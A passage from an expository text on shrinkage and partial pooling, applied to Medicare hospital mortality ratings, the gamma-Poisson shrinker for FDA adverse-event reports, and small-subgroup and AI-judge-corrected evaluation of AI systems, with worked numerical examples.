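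George and colleagues recommend a different calculation. They take all $N$ patients in the country and average the predicted death rate if every one of them had gone to hospital $h$:

$$P_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\alpha_h+x_i'\beta)$$

This is the same operation as poststratification, with all heart-attack patients in the country as the target population. Every hospital's figure refers to the same patients, so the comparison no longer depends on how ill each hospital's own patients were.

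Medicare's ratio has another flaw when the model accounts for the higher risk at small hospitals. There are many small hospitals, but most patients go to large ones, so the average hospital is riskier than the average patient's hospital. Comparing each hospital with the average hospital therefore sets too lenient a standard, and the published rates are too low overall.

With the new calculation, the largest of the revised models classified 906 of the 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as having high mortality. Medicare's model, processed in the same way, classified all 1,116 as average. Most of these hospitals had too few patients for their own records to justify either label, so the revised model's classifications relied mainly on the records of other small hospitals. The assumption that small hospitals resemble one another is better supported than Medicare's assumption, but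 an excellent small hospital still has almost no way to show that it is excellent.

George and colleagues accept that this is a problem. They suggest publishing each estimate with its uncertainty, and finding characteristics that distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones. Volume might matter less with a better predictor, such as information about how a hospital is managed.

### Shrinking towards similar hospitals

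In *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association*, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020) examined how a volume-based target would change the ratings patients see. They studied aortic valve replacement instead of heart attacks, using data on 115,084 Medicare patients at 1,166 hospitals from 2013 to 2015. One model shrank each hospital's estimate towards the overall average, as CMS did, and the other towards the estimates of hospitals with similar volume.

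The table gives the ratio of actual deaths to the deaths predicted from patients' risk factors. A value of 1.90 means 90% more deaths than predicted. The last column gives the median hospital's ratio under the standard model.

| Number of cases | Actual ratio for the group | Median ratio under standard shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

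Standard shrinkage made the typical hospital in all three groups look average. When Glance and colleagues based the shrinkage target on hospital volume, the median ratios no longer differed significantly from the actual ones.

They then converted the death rates into ratings of one to five stars with the algorithm that CMS used for its overall ratings. The two models gave different ratings to 29% of the hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, but to only 8% to 11% of the hospitals in each group with more cases. Of the 93 hospitals in the smallest group that had three stars under standard shrinkage, 56 dropped to one or two stars under the other model.

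Glance and colleagues conclude that the standard method does not significantly distort the ratings of hospitals with at least 25 cases, the minimum CMS required for publishing a result. Their conclusion holds for the star ratings but not for the underlying death rates. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 37% more deaths than predicted, yet the standard model estimated their median death rate as slightly below average. Star ratings group hospitals into only five classes, so two methods can give a hospital the same stars but quite different estimates of its risk.

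Changing the target also did little to identify individual hospitals as outliers. Both methods classified about 99% of hospitals as average when the researchers required a hospital's 95% interval to exclude the national rate before calling it an outlier. A better target corrects the typical estimate for small hospitals, but there is still little data on each one.

### Medicare's later practice

In 2012 a panel of statisticians commissioned by CMS had already recommended that the agency consider such targets and avoid excluding hospitals for low volume. As of 2020, according to Glance and colleagues, CMS still shrank hospitals' estimates towards the overall average and did not publish results for hospitals with fewer than 25 cases. Glance and colleagues knew of no developer that had submitted a volume-based measure to the National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures.

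The labels on Hospital Compare had become somewhat more informative by the site's last years, before CMS replaced it with Care Compare. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, which uses data from 2014 to 2018, counts 52 statistical outliers among 2,231 hospitals on heart-attack deaths, or 2.3%.

The 25-case minimum stops CMS from publishing the most misleading estimates, but it also hides the hospitals with the worst average results. It would exclude between a quarter and a half of all hospitals if applied to the heart-attack caseloads of 2009 to 2012. Glance and colleagues argue that CMS should report on very small hospitals for procedures where the risk of a bad outcome is especially high, though they admit that this would wrongly label some good hospitals as poor.

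## Sparse tables of drug side-effect reports

Medicare's model made small hospitals look safe by pulling all their estimates towards one average. Drug regulators apply shrinkage to even sparser data, but they use it to search for dangerous combinations of drug and side effect. Their standard model assumes that most combinations are close to average and a few are far from it.

Doctors, patients and drug companies send regulators reports of suspected side effects. In a white paper on data mining, the FDA, the American drug regulator, counts 770,000 reports about drugs in 2013 and more than 7 million since 1968. Analysts arrange such reports in a table with a cell for each pair of a drug and an *adverse event*, which is a harm that follows the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. These tables can have millions of cells, most of which contain no reports or one. In *Bayesian data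 mining in large frequency tables* (1999), William DuMouchel proposed a method for them that statisticians now call the *gamma-Poisson shrinker*.

### Observed and expected reports

The method compares the number of reports in a cell with the number expected if drug and event were unrelated. For drug $d$ and event $e$, the expected count is

$$E_{de}=\frac{(\text{reports for drug } d)\times(\text{reports of event } e)}{\text{all reports}}$$

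*Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives an example with itraconazole, an antifungal drug. If seizures make up 1% of all diagnoses in the data and itraconazole has 800 diagnoses, the expected number of seizures is 8. If 24 were observed, the ratio of observed to expected would be 3.

This raw ratio is extremely noisy in sparse cells. Suppose that a million cells each have an expected count of 0.01, and that no drug has any connection with any event. About 10,000 of them will still have at least one report by chance, each with a ratio of 100 or more. About 50 will have two or more reports, and probably none will have three. An analyst who investigated the highest ratios first would spend most of their time on single reports.

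### A prior with two groups

DuMouchel's model treats the count $n_{de}$ as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare events. Its average is the expected count multiplied by the cell's true ratio $\lambda_{de}$, and the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions:

$$n_{de}\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda_{de}E_{de}),\qquad \lambda_{de}\sim P\,\mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha_1,\beta_1)+(1-P)\,\mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha_2,\beta_2)$$

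A gamma distribution describes a positive quantity and has mean $\alpha/\beta$. If a cell with $n$ reports against $E$ expected belongs to a group with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the posterior mean of its ratio is $(\alpha+n)/(\beta+E)$, as though the analyst had already seen $\alpha$ reports against $\beta$ expected.

The mixture has two groups because most drug-event pairs have a ratio near 1, while a small minority have a real association and a higher ratio (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*).

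The method estimates the five parameters from the table itself by choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. Canida and Ihrie (2017) published *openEBGM*, free software for these calculations. Its documentation includes a fit to FDA reports about products such as dietary supplements. The fit uses 17,189 pairs with at least one report, and 93% of those pairs have exactly one. The estimates are $\alpha_1=3.256$, $\beta_1=0.400$, $\alpha_2=2.024$, $\beta_2=1.906$ and $P=0.0653$. So the ordinary group contains 93.5% of cells and has an average ratio of 1.06, while the high group contains 6.5% and has an average ratio of 8.1.

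### Two cells compared

The two hypothetical cells below use these published parameters. The first has 1 report against 0.01 expected. The probability of exactly one report is 7.3% if the cell belongs to the high group and 1.0% if it belongs to the ordinary group. The report raises the probability that the cell belongs to the high group only from 6.5% to 33%, because few cells belong to that group.

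The second cell has 20 reports where 2 were expected. That count is about 3,800 times as probable in the high group as in the ordinary group, so the cell almost certainly belongs to the high group.

The usual summary of the posterior is the *empirical Bayes geometric mean*, or EBGM, which is the shrunk version of the raw ratio:

$$\mathrm{EBGM}=\exp\big(\mathrm{E}[\log\lambda\mid n,E]\big)$$

In the first cell, the geometric mean is 9.2 if the cell belongs to the high group and 1.3 if it belongs to the ordinary one. Averaging the logs of these two values with weights of 33% and 67% gives a combined geometric mean of 2.5. The *EB05* is the 5th percentile of the posterior, so under the model there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is higher.

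| | 1 report, 0.01 expected | 20 reports, 2 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 100 | 10 |
| Probability of the high group | 33% | 99.6% |
| EBGM | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| EB05 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

Shrinkage reverses the ranking of the two cells. The second cell's estimate barely changes because its 20 reports put it in the high group, where a ratio of 10 is not unusual. If the prior had only the ordinary group, that estimate would fall to about 5.5.

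Analysts commonly call a pair a *signal* when its EB05 is above 2, according to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025). By this rule, the second cell is a signal and the first is not. A second report in the first cell would raise its EB05 to about 1.2, and a third would raise it to about 4.3, making it a signal.

The same counts can get a different score in another table, because the prior depends on that table's data. In a plot in the FDA's white paper, a single report with a raw ratio of 10,000 has an EBGM close to 1. A high raw ratio produces a clear signal much more easily with four reports than with one.

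The method also treats the fitted prior as if it were known exactly. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, criticise this shortcut in general, but they argue that it made little difference in DuMouchel's applications, where the prior was estimated very precisely from thousands of cells. The prior is less certain in the supplement data, where one of the published fits puts the high group's share at 6.8%, with a 95% interval from about zero to 14%. If the share were 13% and the other parameters stayed the same, the EBGM would rise from 2.5 to 3.6 for the single-report cell but would hardly change for the cell with 20 reports.

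### Tests on known side effects

Shrinkage should reduce false alarms, but it may miss real side effects or detect them later. Two Pfizer researchers, Hauben and Reich, tested this in *Safety Related Drug-Labelling Changes* (2004) on 136 drug-event pairs involving 39 drugs. All the events were label additions that the FDA listed between June and December 2001.

Hauben and Reich compared EB05 with the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which, unlike EB05, doesn't use shrinkage. The PRR is the event's share of the drug's reports divided by its share of the reports for all other drugs. They counted a drug-event pair as a signal if its PRR was above 2 and its chi-square statistic, which tests whether chance could explain the excess, was above 4. For EB05, they required a value of at least 2. They applied both rules year by year to FDA data going back to 1968.

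The PRR flagged 77 of the 136 pairs (57%). EB05 flagged 40 (29%), all of which the PRR also flagged. The PRR flagged 32 of those 40 pairs earlier than EB05 did and the other eight in the same year. Its lead was one year for nine pairs, two to five years for 18, and more than five years for five. Some of the events that only the PRR flagged were medically serious. Neither rule flagged the remaining 59 pairs, which included cases of liver failure and anaphylaxis.

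This is strong evidence that the usual EB05 rule misses real signals, but shrinkage is only part of the reason. The rule also applies its threshold to a cautious lower bound, whereas the PRR rule applies the same threshold to the ratio itself. Hauben and Reich also adjusted the shrunk measure for age, sex and year of report, which tends to reduce the number of signals.

A third invented cell, again with the supplement prior, has 6 reports against 2 expected. Its ratio is 3 and its chi-square value is about 6, so the PRR rule flags it. Its EBGM is 2.0, but its EB05 is 1.0, below the threshold of 2. If the ratio stayed at 3 as reports accumulated, EB05 would reach 2 only after slightly more than 30 reports. A moderately raised risk can therefore go unflagged under the EB05 threshold for years, even though there is already evidence that the ratio is above 1.

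The study can't measure how many false alarms shrinkage prevented, because every pair in it had led to a label change. (Even a label change doesn't prove that the drug caused the event, since companies sometimes add warnings for legal reasons.) Of the 69 pairs that the PRR flagged alone or earlier, 24 had only one or two reports at the time. Those flags look useful because the sample contains only confirmed concerns, but the full table has a huge number of other cells with one or two reports. In the invented table of unrelated drugs and events, the PRR rule would flag all of the roughly 10,000 cells with a report. The chi-square condition would not exclude them, since one report against 0.01 expected gives a chi-square of about 24.

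Hauben and Reich accept that methods with shrinkage consistently produce fewer signals in real databases. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* also found more signals with the two methods it tried without shrinkage than with two that use it. But we can't tell from the number of signals how many are false.

*A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* tested six ways of finding side effects of two drugs taken together, using simulated data in which the real interactions were known. The best two were a shrinkage method and an unshrunk chi-square method. With suitable thresholds, both kept the false-positive rate below 5% and detected most real interactions in most scenarios. The chi-square method was especially effective when reports of the event were very rare, but it missed more interactions with a stricter threshold. Drug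 pairs are a different problem from single drugs, and the simulation assumed 10,000 reports involving both drugs. Still, the results suggest that an unshrunk measure can avoid most false alarms if its threshold accounts for chance.

The European research project PROTECT reached a similar conclusion for ordinary drug-event pairs. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, analysts can choose a statistic mainly for convenience. The threshold matters more, and it should balance early detection against the number of signals and the staff available to investigate them. A regulator that wants shrinkage without the long delays could therefore lower the EB05 threshold and accept more false alarms.

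The FDA's white paper lists some successes. Its first vaccine safety signal found with the shrinker alone was for seizures with fever in young children who had received the 2010–11 Fluzone flu vaccine. The shrinker also helped compare propylthiouracil and methimazole, which doctors had used interchangeably for more than 60 years to treat children with an overactive thyroid. In patients under 17, propylthiouracil had strong signals for severe liver injury and methimazole did not. These cases show that the method can find real dangers in small groups, but they don't show how often it fails.

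### A disproportion instead of a rate

The gamma-Poisson shrinker measures disproportion, which is how much more often an event appears among a drug's reports than expected from the rest of the table. Unlike MRP, it cannot estimate a rate from side-effect reports, because nobody knows how many people took the drug without reporting anything.

For example, two hypothetical drugs might each have 1,000 reports, 20 of them of liver failure, when the expected number is 2, so the ratio of reported to expected cases is 10 for both. If the first drug has 10,000 users and the second has 10 million, liver failure is reported for one user in 500 of the first drug and one in 500,000 of the second. Reports of harmless events also change the ratio. If publicity about nausea brings in another 1,000 reports for the first drug, its expected number of liver failures doubles to 4 and its ratio falls to 5, although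 the drug is no less dangerous.

A drug's own reports also count towards its expected number. If half of all reports of a rare event involve one drug, those reports double the event's total, which doubles the expected number and halves the drug's ratio. The PRR avoids this by comparing the drug only with other drugs.

These problems come mainly from the reports, not the shrinkage. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* applies the same shrinkage method to health plans' medical records, which show who took each drug and for how long, so researchers can calculate expected counts from actual exposure. Complaints about an AI system have the same limitation as side-effect reports unless someone also counts the conversations that led to no complaint.

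The shrinker has no poststratification step either, because analysts want a ranking of cells to investigate. The basic model also has no cell-level predictors. If a new painkiller has one report of bleeding, the model pools that cell with every other cell in the table and gives no extra weight to similar painkillers. Polson and colleagues describe an extension that adds drug class, type of event and time as predictors, which would bring the model closer to the regression in MRP.

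### Current use

According to the white paper, whose database figures date from 2014, the FDA's centres for drugs, for vaccines and other biological products, and for food all use the *multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker*, an extended version of DuMouchel's method, for routine surveillance. They treat a signal as a reason to read the individual reports and look for other evidence, since a statistical association alone cannot establish that a drug caused the event. Researchers also still commonly use EBGM and EB05. *Two decades of prescription opioid-related cardiovascular safety signals*, a 2026 study of FDA reports, uses both and describes EBGM as the most conservative of the popular measures.

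Regulators elsewhere have used both shrunk and unshrunk measures. *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib* reports that the World Health Organization's Uppsala Monitoring Centre proposed a simpler form of shrinkage. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* explains that the analyst adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count before dividing. This gives 1.5 / 0.51, or 2.9, for the cell with one report and 20.5 / 2.5, or 8.2, for the cell with 20. The method is equivalent to using a single gamma prior with both parameters equal to 0.5, and it ranks the two cells in the same order as EBGM.

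Tan and colleagues think two groups are often too few. Some zeros are inevitable, such as the count of injection-site reactions to a drug taken by mouth, and real associations vary greatly in strength. One newer method starts with as many as 100 gamma distributions and removes those the data don't support. In simulations, such flexible priors estimated the ratios better than the traditional models did, but detected signals only about as well.

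## AI test scores for small subgroups and tasks

Drug regulators use shrinkage to rank cells for investigation, but people who test AI systems usually want a score for each cell, such as how often a speech recogniser makes mistakes with Black women, or how well a chatbot answers questions about contract law. They normally report direct estimates, although a test set of several thousand items may contain only a handful for any one group. Current work on partial pooling for such scores began with two papers in 2024. Both tested it much as Buttice and Highton had tested MRP, by treating a large dataset as the truth and trying to recover its small groups' scores from samples.

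### Intersections of demographic groups

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 diabetes patients. The sample has 620 women over 80, but only six of them are Hispanic. Four racial categories, four age bands and two genders make 32 groups, and nearly half have fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators tend to leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category.

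Herlihy and colleagues instead predict each group's score with a linear regression. It has an indicator for each characteristic, such as being Hispanic, and one for each of the 32 combinations. It also includes a few clinical averages, such as the number of earlier hospital stays. They fit it with the *lasso*, which penalises large coefficients, by minimising

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

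Here $Z_a$ is the direct estimate for group $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ is its sampling variance, $\phi_a$ contains the group's characteristics, and $\theta$ contains the coefficients. With $\lambda=0$ the method reproduces the direct estimates, and with a very large $\lambda$ it gives every group the same score. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

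The lasso treats unusual groups differently from the partial pooling described earlier. If the rest of the model stays fixed, it moves a group's estimate towards the prediction by $\lambda\sigma_a^2/2$, or all the way if the gap is smaller than that, whereas a normal prior removes a fixed fraction of the gap. Suppose the lasso moves the estimate for a group of ten patients by up to 10 points. An estimate 8 points above the prediction would move all the way to it, but one 30 points above would stay 20 points above. With a normal prior and a weight of 0.2 on the group's own data, the second estimate would be only 6 points above.

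To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model referred the 20% of patients at highest risk to a care programme. They treated 73,988 admissions as the ground truth, drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them, and estimated six performance measures for every group. They compared structured regression with direct estimates, two classical shrinkage methods, and a 2021 Bayesian regression that models the system's risk scores.

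Structured regression and the two classical methods were much more accurate than the other two, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. These three methods differed little from each other, so pooling itself seems to matter more than the choice among them. Averaged over all 32 groups, the intervals from structured regression contained the true value about as often as they should. They were also up to 20% narrower than the direct intervals.

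The second dataset had 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers, transcribed by five commercial speech recognisers. Error rates were highest for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Structured regression moved the estimates for Black men and white women towards the average, which made the systems look better for Black men. The estimates moved further when the analysis treated each speaker, instead of each recording, as one observation. There was no larger set of recordings to check the estimates against, so we can't tell whether the lower figure for Black men was more accurate.

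The choice of unit also affected the conclusion about combined disadvantages. The data supported an interaction between race and gender when the researchers treated all recordings as independent, but adding the separate effects was enough to explain the data when they averaged each speaker's recordings. Herlihy and colleagues caution that an interaction may still exist, because 105 speakers provide limited evidence.

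### Topics within a test

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimated how accurately language models answer questions on individual topics. Their empirical Bayes estimator has the same form as a Fay-Herriot model, a weighted average of a topic's own score and a regression prediction. The regression can be of any kind, and they used one that combines many decision trees. They estimate the variance of the true scores around the predictions as

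$$\hat A=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left[(Z_g-\hat f(X_g))^2-\hat\sigma_g^2\right]\right)$$

where $G$ is the number of topics, $Z_g$ is a topic's score, $\hat f(X_g)$ is its prediction and $\hat\sigma_g^2$ is its sampling variance. The usual shrinkage formula then gives the weight on the topic's own score.

In tests with four small language models on 12 multiple-choice datasets, with sampling repeated 1,000 times, the method's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones, and their coverage was mostly above 90% but somewhat low on some datasets. Structured regression performed about as well, with errors 27% to 32% below those of direct estimates.

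In another experiment, every topic had the same number of questions. The table gives typical mean squared errors as a multiple of the direct estimate's error.

| Questions per topic | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression alone becomes a poor choice as the amount of data per topic grows, because its bias remains while the direct estimates improve. Empirical Bayes avoids most of this problem.

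Pooling did not always help. On a set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, the mean squared error was 0.0010 for direct estimates and 0.0016 for empirical Bayes, or typical errors of about 3.2 and 4.0 percentage points. The regression's own error was about 14 points, so giving its predictions even a modest weight could make the estimates worse.

The predictions were weak on the other datasets too. When Fogliato and colleagues removed features one at a time, the topic description made little difference. The language model's identity and stated confidence mattered more, and the predictions for any one model barely changed from topic to topic. The method therefore shrank a model's topic scores towards roughly the same value, as Medicare did with hospitals, and the regression would not identify a topic on which the model was unusually bad.

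### Error in the worst group

Both papers evaluate methods mainly by average error across groups. Fogliato and colleagues also separate small topics from large ones, but neither paper reports the error for the groups with the worst true performance. The pooling formula shows when average error and the error for these groups move in opposite directions.

Suppose a group's true score lies $d$ from its prediction, its direct estimate has sampling variance $s^2$, and the variance between groups is $A$. With weight $w=A/(A+s^2)$ on the group's own data, the mean squared error after pooling is $(1-w)^2d^2+w^2s^2$. This exceeds the direct estimate's error of $s^2$ whenever

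$$d^2>2A+s^2$$

In a hypothetical test with 100 topics of ten questions each, a regression model predicts a score of 80% for every topic. The true score is 5 points away from the prediction in 99 topics and 50% in the last, so the standard deviation between topics is about 6 points. Pooling cuts the average squared error across the test by about 82%. But it raises the typical error for the last topic from 16 points to 26, and the pooled estimate for that topic averages 76% when the true score is 50%.

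The intervals may not reveal this. Fogliato and colleagues use intervals that guarantee 95% coverage only on average across topics. With 200 topics, the guarantee would still hold if the intervals for 190 always contained the true score and the intervals for the other ten never did. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that someone interested in only some of the groups should not try to minimise the average error over all of them.

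### Few runs of expensive tasks

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators have few tasks and can afford few runs of each. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute present Bayesian multilevel models and software for such data. The institute's shorter account for general readers, also titled *HiBayES*, adds that the framework could reduce the data needed and so the cost of testing.

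The multilevel models follow the nested structure of the test data. Repeated runs belong to an item, items belong to a subdomain such as one coding test, and subdomains belong to a domain such as coding. Several AI models usually attempt the same items. With partial pooling at each level, a low score on one reasoning test can lower the estimate for another.

One of their worked analyses uses GAIA, a test of AI assistants with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran four AI models, two of them with varying amounts of reasoning, and collected 11,650 results, with ten runs per task and model. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. This would be very unlikely if every run had the same chance of success. With a 50% chance, for example, ten runs would all succeed or all fail only 0.2% of the time.

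Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the chance of success vary between tasks according to a beta distribution. This distribution can place most tasks near 0% or 100%. The model fitted better than an ordinary binomial version or one that ignored reasoning effort. Of two OpenAI models, o3-mini did better with more reasoning at every level of difficulty. More reasoning also helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones.

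When a task nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, running it more times adds little information about other tasks. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5 (an invented figure), ten runs would give about as much information as 1.8 independent observations. Partial pooling can account for this correlation, but it can't replace data from tasks that weren't tested.

With little data, the results also depend heavily on the prior. In another analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The prior on the standard deviation between domains was a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 logits, or about 2.5 percentage points for scores near 50%. The thousands of questions outweighed this prior. But with 20 coding questions and a between-domain standard deviation of 0.1, the coding score would get a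 weight of only about 0.05 in the estimate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting a model, which should reveal such strong assumptions.

### Comparison with the bootstrap

A common alternative to a multilevel model is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and measures how much the result varies. Resampling individual results treats them as independent. For agents that operate computers, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) finds that resampling only runs greatly understates uncertainty because it ignores differences between tasks. The *cluster bootstrap* instead resamples whole groups and keeps all the results in each group it draws, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

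*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, the cluster bootstrap, and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering tests and an agent test. Methods that ignored hierarchical structure gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between AI models. The hierarchical Bayesian models were less biased on the question-answering tests. On the agent test, their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

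This is useful evidence for evaluators who can do only a few runs, but stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. When data are scarce, a prior keeps estimates steady even if it pulls them toward the wrong value. For example, a method that always estimated the effect of reasoning as zero would be perfectly stable, but it would be wrong whenever reasoning had an effect.

With few clusters, the cluster bootstrap's intervals can contain the true value only slightly less often than they should. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business analysis, its 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. A simple interval that adjusted for the small number of clusters did so 93% to 95% of the time. Someone who needs only an overall score may not need a multilevel model, but neither kind of interval improves the estimates for individual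 small groups.

Methods can disagree sharply about how much unusual combinations matter. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how much of the variation in several agent tests comes from interactions between tasks and AI models, where a particular model does unusually well or badly on a particular task. A Bayesian multilevel analysis attributed 1% to 11% of the variation to these interactions, while a method with fewer assumptions attributed 40% to 57%. The paper prefers the Bayesian figures because uneven group sizes probably distorted the others, and it recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods for sparse data. The gap matters because a statistical model that underestimates interactions will pull estimates too far toward the average and hide failures that affect only one combination.

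### NIST's case for mixed models

In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, published AI 800-3, which presents *generalised linear mixed models* (GLMMs) as a tool for AI evaluation. The multilevel logistic regression in MRP is a GLMM. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on the exact questions in a test, from *generalised accuracy*, the expected score on the larger population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two AI models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

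NIST applied generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs) to results from 22 language models on three tests. The GLMMs gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler methods, often with narrower intervals. They also provided information that an average score leaves out. For example, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on the table task when asked the same question repeatedly, but their performance varied more from question to question than on the fallacy task.

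GLMMs need more assumptions about the data than an ordinary average does, and NIST claims the gain in precision only for models that describe the data well. An ordinary average with its usual standard error already gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy, and running each question several times makes the estimate more precise. NIST says that a GLMM provides some ways to check its assumptions, and that these checks can expose faults in the test.

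On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models. Labels that seem informative to people may therefore be weak cell-level predictors of where an AI system fails.

### Users and rare failures

These studies use the pooling half of MRP, but they estimate results for groups and test questions and do not poststratify to an AI system's users. Herlihy and colleagues estimate only a score for each group. Fogliato and colleagues weight every topic equally when they average the errors. NIST's generalised accuracy refers to a larger population of questions like those in the test, but people may ask an AI system quite different questions.

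The choice of weights can change an overall score considerably. Luettgau and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall performance midway between its coding and reasoning scores, which gives the two equal weight. They argue that a raw average, about 78%, gives too much influence to the larger set of reasoning questions. But equal weights are also arbitrary if the aim is to describe people's experience. If 90% of a hypothetical group's requests were coding questions like those in the test, the model's poststratified score for that group would be about 51%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives another reason to examine separate scores as well as the average, citing a benchmark in which no AI model was consistently best across all scenarios, even among the overall leaders.

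These studies also measure common outcomes, as the Xbox poll did with support for Obama. The hospital model referred 20% of patients by design, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more than half of the coding questions wrong. Other failures, such as harmful replies, may be rare.

For accuracy scores, Fogliato and colleagues estimate the sampling variance as $Z_g(1-Z_g)/n_g$. In a cell with no failures in 20 uses, this gives a variance of zero. The cell's own data then get a weight of 1, so the method would do no pooling and would estimate a failure rate of exactly zero. That estimate can be misleading, because a cell with a true failure rate of 5% has a 36% chance of producing no failures in 20 uses.

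Herlihy and colleagues avoid a variance of zero by averaging the variance over all groups, but the normal approximation is still inaccurate when failures are rare. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. For a cell with 20 uses, the averaged variance implies a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A single failure gives a direct estimate of 5%, about seven standard errors above the overall rate, which looks like very strong evidence that the cell is more dangerous than average. But about 2% of cells this size would have at least one failure by chance even if their true failure rate were 1 in 1,000.

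The binomial and beta-binomial models in HiBayES avoid both errors because they calculate the probability of the actual count. A cell with no failures in 20 uses still gets an estimated failure rate above zero, and a cell with one failure doesn't automatically look dangerous.

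## Live AI conversations graded by sample

A test set only approximates what people ask, but a company that runs an AI assistant has records of real conversations. People can grade only a small share of them. A second language model, or *AI judge*, can grade them all, but its errors may differ from topic to topic. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines the human and AI grades, then pools the results across cells.

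The method treats all the conversations from a chosen period as a fixed population and estimates the average grade in each cell, called a *domain*. A cell might be one type of conversation with one AI model. The method needs no census because the company's logs give the exact number of conversations in every cell.

### Correcting an AI judge

The judge first grades every conversation, and people then grade a random sample. In the sample, the gap between the two sets of grades shows how far off the judge is on average, and the analyst adjusts the judge's overall average by that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its name. For a cell with $N_i$ conversations, of which people grade a simple random sample of $n_i$, the estimate is

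$$\hat\theta_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{\text{all } j} f_{ij}+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{\text{sampled } j}(y_{ij}-f_{ij})$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the judge's grade for conversation $j$ and $y_{ij}$ is the human grade. In an invented example, the judge's grades for 1,000 conversations average 72 out of 100. People grade 50 of those conversations and give an average of 64, while the judge's average for the same 50 is 70. The judge's grades are about 6 points too high, so the estimated average for all 1,000 is 66.

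The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. If the standard deviation is 20 points for human grades and 12 points for the differences between human and judge grades, the standard error from 50 human grades falls from 2.8 points to 1.7. With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the human grades themselves, which makes the estimate less precise than the plain human average. A common remedy is to multiply the judge's grades by a number $\lambda$, estimated by regressing human grades on the judge's, which is near zero when the judge's grades are useless for predicting human ones.

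Survey statisticians have used both versions since the 1970s. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the first is identical to the difference estimator and that the version with $\lambda$ is the generalised regression estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also noted the first equivalence.

When a cell has only a few human grades, its correction is very noisy. It is tempting to calculate one correction from all the cells together, but Mozer explains why this biases comparisons. Suppose a judge overrates English replies by 2 points and Swahili replies by 10, and the true average is 70 in both languages. With equal numbers of human grades, the shared correction is 6 points, so the estimates are 66 for English and 74 for Swahili. The worse-judged language looks 8 points better, and more human grades would only make that false difference more precise. (These numbers are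 invented.)

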